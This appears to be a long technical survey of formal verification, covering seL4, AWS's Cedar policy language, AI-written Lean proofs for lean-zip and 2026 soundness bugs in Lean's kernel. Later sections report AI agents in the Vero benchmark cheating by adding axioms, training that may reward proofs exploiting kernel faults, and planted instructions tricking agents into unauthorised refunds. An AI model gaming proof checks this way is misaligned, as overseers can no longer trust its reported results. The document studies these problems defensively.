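| 64-bit RISC-V, with real-time scheduling | Proved by July 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |

The compiler remains in the trusted code base wherever the machine code has no proof. All the proofs are for a kernel running on a single processor core, and a version for several cores is in progress.

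### The helicopter test

Most of the software on a real machine runs above the kernel and has not been proved correct. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well a verified kernel can protect such a machine in its HACMS programme, using Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA gained enough control of the original version to crash it or send it anywhere.

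Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of the mission computer, which talks to the ground station and passes commands to a separate flight computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the steps. The engineers first moved the existing Linux system into a virtual machine on top of the seL4 kernel. This step alone added no security. They then split the system into isolated parts and rewrote the critical ones, including those for communication and encryption. The camera software stayed on an ordinary Linux system in its own virtual machine.

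*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* also reports that the attackers in the new test received all the code and documentation, access to all external communication, and full administrator rights on the camera's virtual machine. From there they could do anything to the camera software and send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives, but they could not break out into other components. During a flight in February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the helicopter. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course without the safety pilot on board touching the controls.

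The camera software was no harder to attack than before, but an attacker who controlled it could no longer get as far into the rest of the system. The test is good evidence of this because the attackers were given control of the camera software at the start, which they would normally have had to gain themselves. It is weaker evidence about the critical components, which the attackers were not given control of. The engineers wrote several of these in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors and similar crashes but doesn't ensure that a program makes the right decisions. If the encryption component had accepted a forged command, the kernel would still have delivered it.

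The theorems did not cover the whole aircraft either. The argument that the kernel's isolation kept the flight safe was informal. At the time, the proofs for versions of the kernel that host virtual machines stopped at functional correctness, so the integrity theorem did not formally apply to the isolation of the camera's Linux system.

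## Cedar: a proved model beside tested production code

The seL4 team proved theorems about the code that runs, and had to repair the proofs whenever an important part of the kernel changed. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, took a less laborious approach with Cedar, its open-source language for access rules. Its engineers proved theorems about a short model in Lean and wrote the production program separately in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. They then tested the program against the model.

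Cedar lets developers keep access rules separate from the rest of an application. When a user tries to open a document, the application sends a request to Cedar's authorizer, which checks the request against the rules and allows or denies it. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports about 1.17 million downloads and names MongoDB and StrongDM among the companies that use Cedar in production.

### One request and two policies

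A Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain requests. These two policies about refunds are adapted from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*:

```text
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.now };
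```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is what they want to act on, and the context holds other facts about the request. The permit policy covers refunds of less than $500, and the forbid policy covers orders more than 90 days old.

Suppose that on 1 June an employee requests a $300 refund for an order from 1 February. The permit matches, because 300 is less than 500. The forbid matches too, because the 90 days ended on 2 May. A matching forbid overrides any permit, so the authorizer refuses. If the order were from 1 May, only the permit would match and the refund would go through. A $600 refund for that order would match neither policy, and the authorizer refuses any request that no policy permits.

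Policies can also contain mistakes. If someone writing the forbid misspells `orderDate`, the authorizer looks for an attribute that doesn't exist, and Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. Ignoring a broken permit can only lead to a refusal, but ignoring this broken forbid would let the refund for the February order through. Cedar therefore has a validator, which checks policies against a schema before anyone uses them. The schema lists the attributes that requests and data may have, and their types.

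### Theorems about the model

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, call their method verification-guided development. They first wrote a Lean model that people could read and a computer could run. Slightly shortened, the authorizer's decision is one line:

```lean
if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty then allow else deny
```

Here `forbids` and `permits` are the sets of policies that match the request. The team proved that a request is refused if any forbid matches or if no permit does, and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. These theorems are almost as close to the code as `allow_sound` was for the spending check. The team also proved that the decision stays the same under slicing, a shortcut that lets the authorizer skip policies that name a different principal, action or resource.

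The hardest theorem to prove is that if the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it on a request that fits the schema never produces a type error. Such proofs work up from the smallest parts of an expression. For example, if the validator accepts `a < b`, it has established that both sides are numbers. If each side does evaluate to a number, the comparison can't fail. The proof needs an argument like this for every construct in the language. The theorem doesn't rule out every error, and arithmetic overflow can still make Cedar ignore a policy.

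| Component | Lean model (lines) | Lean proofs (lines) | Production Rust (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | None |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | None | None | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The Rust code is much longer partly because it includes optimisations and helpful error messages.

AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that the model and proofs took six months, including 18 person-days for the proof about the validator. The team had a head start because it was porting models and proofs it had already written in Dafny, another verification tool (Cedar proposal, 2023). Even so, the project took far less work than the 20 person-years spent on the seL4 kernel, whose proof covers far more complicated code and extends to the program that runs. Lean checks all of Cedar's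 proofs in about three minutes, and AWS doesn't release a new version until the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

While working on the proofs, the team found four bugs, all in the validator. One could make it run forever on certain inputs. Lean accepts a recursive function only if it can prove that the function terminates, and the team found this bug while writing the termination proof.

### Testing the Rust code against the model

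None of these theorems covers the Rust code. To check that code against the Lean model, the team uses differential random testing, which gives both programs the same generated inputs and reports any disagreement. Each test runs for six hours a day, usually long enough for millions of inputs. The Lean authorizer takes about 6 microseconds per input and the Rust one about 10, so the model doesn't slow the tests down.

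If a generator chooses a policy and a request independently at random, the policy will probably mention an attribute that the request lacks. Both programs then report an error, and the test reveals little about the rest of the code. The team's main generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that refer to the data. Another generator allows type errors, to test how the programs handle them.

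Tests that ran every line of code weren't enough either. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the main generator were just `true` or `false`. The team added a generator for more varied expressions, which reduced the share to 9.7%.

Testing found 21 bugs. Comparing the Rust code with the model revealed ten of them, and property-based tests revealed the other eleven. Property-based tests check a general property of the Rust code without using a model, for instance that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. They were especially useful for the parser, which has no Lean model.

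Some of the disagreements came from errors in the model. For example, it rejected the valid `::` notation in IPv6 addresses. In another case, the two programs measured the length of a string differently, much as the leftpad function and its reader did. The team dropped that feature because they decided it confused users more than it helped them.

### What random testing cannot exclude

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. One was in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that determines whether a user belongs to a group. A mistake there is serious in an access check, but the generators never produced an input that revealed it. The tests also missed the validator's endless loop, because the generators were extremely unlikely to produce an input that triggered it. Other bugs involved malformed policies, which the generators did not produce systematically, or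 functions that no differential test called.

If ten million independent random inputs produce no disagreement between the model and the production code, one can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10 million inputs from the same generator. That bound does not apply to inputs that an attacker chooses.

Code around the authorizer can fail too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) each recorded a security fault in CedarJava, a version of Cedar for Java programs. Both faults concerned its input handling, which the Lean model doesn't describe. OSV lists the second as high severity, at 8.8 out of 10.

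### Why the team did not prove the code it runs

AWS could have compiled and run the Lean code, but Disselkoen and colleagues decided against it because few developers know Lean and the language lacks many useful libraries. Lean also compiles to C, so an engineer investigating a failure might have to trace it through generated C code, and a bug in Lean's compiler could introduce a memory error that Rust would have prevented. The team would also have needed a faster, fuller Lean version for production and a proof that it matched the readable one. By contrast, LeanGuard, a research checker for AI agents' tool calls, runs the same Lean code that its proofs cover.

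Proving the Rust code itself correct was also unattractive in 2024. The available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library and supported only certain ways of writing code. Engineers would probably have had to rewrite parts of Cedar for each release to make the proofs possible.

AWS made a different choice for Cedar's symbolic compiler, which it wrote, proved and runs in Lean. The compiler turns policies into logical formulas, and an automatic solver searches for a request that one set of policies allows and another refuses. In one of AWS's examples, a developer splits a photo-sharing policy into three simpler ones that appear to mean the same. The analysis shows that the new version is stricter, because its forbid rule stops people from seeing their own private photos. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 75 milliseconds per analysis, which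 would be slow if it ran on every request but is fine for someone editing policies.

The compiler's proof connects the formulas to the Lean model, but only tests connect that model to the production authorizer, which is written in Rust. AWS's claim that the proof ensures the compiler's analysis exactly matches what policies do in production is therefore a little too strong.

### Translating production Rust into a proof assistant

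Tools for verifying Rust have since improved. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook, Delmas and colleagues, describes what they believe is the largest verification campaign for any software library. The campaign targets code that the Cedar team had considered largely out of reach for such tools.

Engineers can also translate production Rust into a proof assistant automatically instead of writing a separate model. Klaus (2026), in *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, did this for part of Binder, the system through which Android apps communicate with system services. Binder's driver runs in the Linux kernel and has a deserializer, which turns bytes from apps into structured objects. Any app can send it malicious bytes. Rust prevents most memory errors here, but a program can still panic, or stop abruptly after an error. A panic in the kernel can disable the device.

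The tool Charon extracted the Rust code into an intermediate form, but a second tool, Aeneas, failed to translate this into Lean because the deserializer uses a union, a piece of memory that a program can read as several types. Klaus replaced the union with an array of 40 bytes and wrote functions that read each field from its position in the array. The Rust compiler checks that these positions and sizes match the kernel's real data structures. AI systems wrote some of the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked all of them.

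The resulting theorem is that for any bytes from an app, the deserializer returns either a valid object or an error code, and never panics. The proof depends on one unproved assumption about Rust's function for measuring the size of a type. It applies to the version with the array and doesn't cover the rest of the driver. Never panicking is also a limited guarantee, because a deserializer that rejected every input would satisfy it.

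Klaus also ran all of the Linux kernel's Rust, about 92,000 lines, through the extraction stage and found no language feature that stopped it. This result is encouraging, but Binder also passed this stage before Aeneas failed on it.

Other researchers have used Rocq to verify code from ACE, a security monitor for confidential computing, which protects a virtual machine's memory even from the operator of the host computer. ACE represents each page of memory by a token, and one function divides the token for a large page into tokens for smaller ones. The function uses Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which permits operations that the compiler can't check, so someone has to show that the smaller pages stay inside the original and don't overlap. The researchers want their tool to produce proofs that Rocq can check independently.

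These approaches avoid the risk that a handwritten model differs from the production code, but they add the translation from Rust to the trusted code base unless somebody proves it correct. Cedar's handwritten model also gives readers a short description of what the program should do, which automatically translated code rarely provides.

### Cedar between an AI agent and its tools

An AI agent affects the outside world by asking the software around it to call tools, such as a refund service. AWS argues that security engineers must treat the language model inside an agent as untrusted, because it makes mistakes and an attacker can hide instructions in the text it reads. AWS therefore uses Cedar in its AgentCore Gateway, which stands between agents and their tools. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the policy feature's general release in March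 2026.

The gateway turns each tool call into a Cedar request and forwards the call only if the policies allow it. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that each tool becomes an action and that policies can test the tool's inputs. Those inputs come from the language model and may be wrong or malicious. Facts about the user, such as their role, can come from a login token that the model can't alter. The gateway also hides any tool that the policies would never allow.

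The refund policies above block a $5,000 refund even if a planted instruction has tricked the agent into requesting it. But the policies can still be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds may be "$500 or less", but its policy tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it rejects a refund of exactly $500. No theorem about Cedar would reveal this mistake.

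Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so an agent could make ten refunds of $499. In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a rule that caps transfers at $5,000. If the rule counts only completed transfers, three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 all pass, because none has finished when the checks run. Two simultaneous payments caused the same problem for the spending check. If the rule counts requests instead, the third transfer fails.

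Dogwood answers each question about the past and passes the answer to Cedar as part of the context. Cedar's theorems take that answer as given. Cedar's analysis tools can't examine rules about the past, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. AgentCore also has a loophole, because the caller chooses which session each request belongs to. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count, so a limit of three refunds applies to each session and not to the caller's total.

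The gateway does not achieve complete mediation if an agent can also run commands on a computer and reach the same services that way. AWS's Strands Box, in preview since October 2026, tries to close this gap by putting the agent in a sandbox and sending its commands, tool calls and network traffic through policy checks. In Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), AWS engineer Marc Brooker concedes that this requires more trusted code, including complicated interpreters, and that bugs there could let an agent bypass the policy. He says AWS wrote that code in Rust and invested in testing it to reduce this risk. The policy checks also don't cover files that a user grants to the agent directly, and only the operating system restricts access to them.

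## lean-zip: proofs written by AI agents, and the faults they left uncovered

People wrote the proofs for RockSalt, the seL4 kernel and Cedar, but in early 2026 AI agents wrote both the program and the proofs for lean-zip, a Lean version of the C compression library zlib. Many systems use zlib to shrink data and restore it later. Much of that data comes from strangers, so a decompressor, like a checker, has to handle input designed to break it.

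### A theorem within ten days

Kim Morrison, a researcher at the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, ran the project as an experiment with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that Claude had no special training in theorem proving and worked with minimal human guidance. Claude first wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core, and this implementation passed zlib's existing tests. The next step was to state and prove theorems about it. Claude then started on a faster version, with proofs that the two versions give the same results.

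CC's talk *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) puts the work at about 660 Claude sessions and 653 accepted sets of changes between 19 February and 22 April. De Moura published the main theorem on 28 February, so it took less than ten days if CC's starting date is right. Neither reports how many hours Morrison spent, so the effort can't be compared directly with that of the seL4 proof.

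With shorter names, the theorem is:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes, `level` sets how much the compressor trades speed for smaller output, and `.ok data` means decompression succeeds and returns `data`. So compressing any input smaller than 1 GiB (about 1.07 billion bytes) and then decompressing the result returns the original.

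According to de Moura, the size limit bounds the "fuel" in Claude's proof, a counter that runs down so that a computation has to end. The zlib format doesn't require the limit, and de Moura says a human engineer would probably have removed it. A later version on Lean's website instead lets the caller set a maximum output size, which allows a program to refuse a zip bomb, a small file that expands until it exhausts the computer's memory.

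### Functions that return their input

Suppose `compress` and `decompress` both return their input unchanged. They satisfy the theorem for every input, but no file gets smaller.

A more realistic mistake would be to misread one of the tables in the DEFLATE standard and use the wrong table in both functions. The two errors would cancel and the theorem would still hold, but the library couldn't open files compressed by any other program. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not files an attacker makes by hand.

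The agents also proved the same round trip for raw DEFLATE data and for gzip, a related file format. Kiran Gopinathan, who tested the library in April 2026 and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, says the proofs also cover Huffman codes, which give common symbols shorter codes, and the CRC32 checksum. But de Moura's evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib is the test suite. A library that returned its input unchanged would fail any test that opens a file compressed by zlib. The tests could still miss a rarer disagreement, as Cedar's much larger tests did.

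Proving that a decompressor follows the standard requires a definition of the format in the proof assistant, separate from the code. Senjak (2018) wrote one for DEFLATE in Coq, and also proved that a decompressor inverts his compressor. He called the formal definition of the standard his main contribution and described it as well tested. It needed testing because the official standard is written in English, and no proof can show that a formal definition agrees with an English text.

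### 105 million attempts to break it

Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and the connection to the original C library from a copy of lean-zip, then asked Claude to find faults in it. He worried that Claude might give up too early if it knew the code was verified.

Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, such as gzip decompression and ZIP extraction, and completed 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib, and used tools that detect when a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory.

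None of this turned up a memory error in the library's own code. Claude did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because each array starts with a 24-byte header. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around:

```text
(2^64 − 1) + 24  =  2^64 + 23, which the processor stores as 23
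```

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and has the operating system read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by listing that size for its contents. The same kind of overflow made the spending check approve an enormous payment. The runtime fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan published. The round-trip theorem remained true because the fault was in the code that runs programs, not in the kernel that checks proofs.

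Claude also found a denial-of-service vulnerability in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. If an archive listed its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the size of the file. No theorem covered this part of lean-zip, although Gopinathan had described the code he tested as purely verified.

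The archive reader could trigger both faults because it passed the claimed size to the runtime without checking it. Comparing that size with the file's real size would have blocked both malicious files, although the runtime would have stayed dangerous for other programs. Preventing the faults by proof would have required a theorem about all possible files, like the one for Binder's deserializer, stating that the reader never requests more bytes than the file contains. A round-trip theorem for archives would not have helped, because it would cover only lean-zip's own archives, which would state their sizes correctly.

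It is unclear how much the proofs contributed to the absence of memory errors, which Gopinathan calls remarkable. Lean prevents most such errors even in programs with no theorems about them. A programmer who reads from an array normally has to prove that the position exists or accept a check while the program runs. An unverified Lean version of zlib might have done just as well, but Gopinathan did not test one. His tools looked for crashes and memory errors, so they would not have detected the library returning the wrong data without crashing, a fault that the round-trip theorem rules out.

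### A compiler and three distributed systems

An earlier test of CompCert, the C compiler proved correct in Rocq, had a better comparison. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the results. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimiser, the part that rewrites a program to make it faster. As Gopinathan notes, they found none in CompCert's verified optimisations, but did find some in its unverified front end, which reads the source code. Because the unverified compilers failed the same tests, this is good evidence that the proof made a difference.

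*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems in which several computers coordinate by exchanging messages. It found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the protocols to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the 16 could crash a server or give users wrong results.

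This suggests that testers of a verified program should concentrate on the code that passes data into the proved core and on the libraries and runtime beneath it, because random tests of the core itself will probably find little.

### What AI systems could prove by mid-2026

In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer describes writing a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decompressor repeatedly uses a table to find its next state. Several language models proved that this next state is always in the table, along with three other facts about it. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to rewrite the code that builds the table, because its original style made proofs difficult. The decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one.

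AI systems do well on benchmarks made of small, separate programs. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, asked models to write code with a proof for each of 423 Lean specifications. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% of them with up to 50 attempts and searches per specification. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, report 92.7% success on 782 programs in Dafny, a language whose automatic solver completes a proof once the programmer has supplied enough hints.

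Larger programs are harder for agents to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 43 software projects, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had to write the missing functions of each project and prove every specification within 90 minutes. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

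The remaining specifications often depended on a few shared invariants that the agents had failed to find. Invariants had also taken most of the effort in the first stage of the seL4 proof. Ye and colleagues found that agents settled on an implementation early and then kept working on the proofs, even when changing the code would have made the proofs easier.

In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The new code was correct but less efficient, and the specifications did not require speed. Agents also tried to cheat. The grader rejects several kinds of cheating, including proofs that rely on axioms the agent added. Cheating accounted for 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete.

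People and AI systems can also share the work. Slides on Lean's website describe how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that manage digital money. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey supplied the new ideas, including two days of work on function calls. The project produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days. It would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI, though no one repeated the work without AI to check.

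### What people still have to read

When AI systems write proofs and the kernel checks them, people don't have to read the proofs, but they still have to read each theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

De Moura argues that trying to prove a statement exposes wrong assumptions. This works when the statement is false, because the proof fails and someone may ask why. It doesn't work when the statement is too weak. For example, a company might want to prove that its payment program never overdraws an account:

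```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Nat) :
    balance - amount ≥ 0
```

Natural numbers have no negative values, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. This makes the theorem true of every payment, even one of a million dollars from an empty account. An AI system would prove it immediately, and the kernel would accept the proof. A person proving it by hand might wonder why it was so easy.

Mistakes like this are common even in published collections of formal statements. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five sets of mathematical problems used to measure AI provers. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements, counting different versions of the same set separately, and got 4,833 warnings. These included 796 about subtraction of the kind above and 1,518 about division by zero, whose result Lean defines as zero.

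Most of the warnings may be harmless, but 398 came with machine-checked evidence of a serious fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of the 398 came from one collection, ProverBench, where the checks flagged the use of axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. These figures are for mathematics, and the rate for software specifications could be higher or lower.

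Some of the faulty statements had assumptions that contradicted each other. One problem concerned the shortest period of a repeating word. Its Lean version required that no smaller number be a period, but defined "period" in a way that always included zero. No word could meet these assumptions, so a prover could derive any conclusion from them. A safety theorem with this fault would be valid but would never apply to a real system.

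Faulty statements can make a prover look worse or better than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried two AI provers on 20 statements with proven faults. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable, but after corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak can make a prover look better. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the formal version was easier than the problem he had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until then.

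AI systems can help to review statements, but so far they raise too many false alarms to replace people. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches between problems and their Lean versions, it found 91% of them, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real. That model is older than the ones in the coding benchmarks above, so newer models may do better. Vero lets agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors while Ye and colleagues were building the benchmark. This method can't detect a specification that is too easy to satisfy.

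A weak specification also makes people read more code. The round-trip theorem is a few lines long, but someone who wants to know whether lean-zip compresses data has to read the compressor or trust the tests. De Moura suggests using a simple, slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. AI systems can then write the fast program and prove that the two always agree, so people only have to read the simple one. Cedar's engineers already had a readable model like this, but they could only test their production code against it.

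## Faults in the proof assistants themselves

If people stop reading proofs because the kernel checks them, a bug in the kernel matters more. A soundness fault is a bug that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and one false statement is enough to prove all the others. For example, if a kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by the total of any list of payments proves that the total is 0, which is within every limit.

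Lean has a proposition called `False`, which should have no proof. Anyone who obtains one, here named `bad`, can write:

```lean
theorem always_within (limit spent amount : Nat) :
    spent + amount ≤ limit :=
  False.elim bad
```

`False.elim` is the standard rule that anything follows from a contradiction. By this theorem, a payment of a million dollars is within a limit of 100. The same method would also prove the overflowing version of the spending check correct.

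A soundness fault doesn't change how a checker runs or invalidate proofs that don't use the fault. Once developers have repaired the kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs, and those that depended on the fault will fail. The danger is that people may have acted on a false proof before the repair.

### Why some kernels are much larger than others

HOL Light, a proof assistant designed around a minimal kernel, has a kernel of only about 400 lines of code. Isabelle's kernel has several thousand lines, and the kernels of Rocq and Lean have tens of thousands. Dvořák (2025) asked other Lean users for a figure in *Trusted codebase size*, and Floris van Doorn guessed about 20,000 lines for Lean's kernel. He put independent checkers for Lean at 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including code that only displays formulas. These figures can be compared only by order of magnitude, because the projects use different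 programming languages and count different code as the kernel.

Most of the difference comes from the logic. HOL Light's kernel has ten basic rules of inference. When a user defines a new data type, such as a tree, code outside the kernel builds it from simpler objects and proves its properties using those rules, so a mistake in that code can't produce a false theorem. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel itself checks the definition of a data type and generates the rules for reasoning about it. It also runs programs while checking proofs, so it needs caches and fast arithmetic. In exchange, users get one language for both programs and proofs, so Cedar's engineers could run their Lean model as a test.

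Size isn't a reliable guide to the number of faults. *Lean4Lean*, a paper about a second kernel for Lean, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. Rocq had about one critical bug a year, by the count of researchers who worked on verifying its kernel. People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, as one of its creators acknowledges in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

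### The faults of 2026

In 2026, people using AI systems began to find these faults much faster. Tristan Stérin found seven in Rocq with Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Patrick Hulin found one in Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which announced the repair on 22 July, reports that the fault let a malicious program running inside Lean obtain a proof of `False`. A finished definition must not contain free variables, which are temporary names such as the n in "let n be an even number", but the kernel didn't check this for one kind of definition.

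Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep applying the same rule: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove this for almost a century. Kumar produced his apparent disproof with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it.

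skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes de Moura's account of what had happened. A data type can have parameters, just as a list has a type for its entries. When one type's definition used another, the kernel replaced part of the definition with a simpler type that it generated itself. Parameters that no stored data used disappeared in the replacement before the kernel had checked them, so an invalid expression could hide there. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, does catch such expressions. But a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean while it processes a file, can send a definition directly to the kernel.

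On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in April, reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) lists every earlier release of Lean 4 as vulnerable and rates the severity at 6.8 out of 10. To exploit the fault, an attacker has to get somebody to run a metaprogram, for example by building a project that contains one.

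Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda did check the parameters, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had a different fault. It didn't verify the name of a structure's type when a proof took a field from the structure, so it accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never examined. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and the fix came a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that his model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

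The search for related problems continued. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists three soundness bugs besides the two from July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported another three, which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the fixes, released on 21 August.

The first of Selsam's faults was in a cache. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by computation. Its test never reports unequal expressions as equal, but it misses some equalities. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. Once it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal, even if the direct test on A and C would have failed. The result for A and C therefore depended on what the kernel had compared before. Because of this, a crafted input made the kernel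 generate two contradictory parts of a definition.

The second fault involved a rule that keeps Lean's logic consistent. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, one proof that some number is less than 5 might supply 0 as the number, and another might supply 1. If a program could extract the number from a proof, it would get 0 from the first and 1 from the second, and because the two proofs are equal, 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore forbids this extraction. But when it couldn't determine whether certain expressions were proofs, it treated them as ordinary data instead of rejecting them. nanoda had the same fault.

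The third was an integer overflow like the one in the spending check. Lean's runtime uses a 32-bit counter to track the number of references to each object in memory. An input that made the counter wrap around could cause the runtime to release memory that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of `False`. The August release also required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept wrong results.

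### A calculation that the kernel takes on trust

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is true, but its real proof is very long. In its write-up, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the company explains that the kernel was not at fault this time.

Some proofs need a long calculation. Lean's kernel can do it step by step, or the user can choose native evaluation, in which Lean compiles the calculation, runs it at full speed and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The axiom is true only if the compiled program agrees with the mathematical definition.

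Lean's definition of one function, which cuts a piece out of a string, disagreed with the compiled code. If the requested position was far beyond the end of the string, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Calculating from the definition therefore proved that the piece was empty, while native evaluation added an axiom that it was not. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while testing GPT-5.6 on code review, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days.

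Native evaluation adds Lean's compiler, native routines and runtime to the trusted code base. This includes the runtime code in which Claude found a buffer overflow while testing lean-zip. Other kernels can't check such a proof, because they don't have Lean's compiler. The proof of a safety theorem intended for sceptical readers should avoid native evaluation wherever the kernel can do the calculation itself.

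### Honest authors and hostile ones

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, whose authors may make mistakes but want a valid proof, from malicious ones, whose authors look for any way to get a statement accepted. It counts unreviewed proofs and programs by AI systems as malicious, whatever the person who requested them intended.

The faults of 2026 mattered little to honest authors. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), each of Selsam's three faults needed a deliberately constructed input and would not arise from ordinary source code. An engineer who proves a checker correct by hand is far more likely to state the wrong theorem than to accidentally trigger a kernel fault that lets an invalid proof pass.

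Some developers train AI systems to write proofs by rewarding those that the proof assistant accepts. A proof that exploits a fault in the kernel earns the same reward as a real one, so training may strengthen whatever behaviour led to it. Agents in the Vero benchmark had already tried cruder tricks, such as adding axioms. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, by two specialists who go by Max and Thomas, points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found the Lean faults because someone asked them to or while cheating in training.

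To guard against hostile suppliers of proof-carrying code, Appel and colleagues made their proof checker short enough to inspect. A checker with 20,000 lines is hard to inspect.

### Checking a stranger's proof

The simplest precaution is to list the axioms that a theorem depends on. Lean has a command for this, which normally lists at most three standard axioms. For the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it listed a fourth, which named the native calculation. An unfinished proof also adds an axiom to the list, but a kernel fault does not. The list for the false proof of 28 July was empty.

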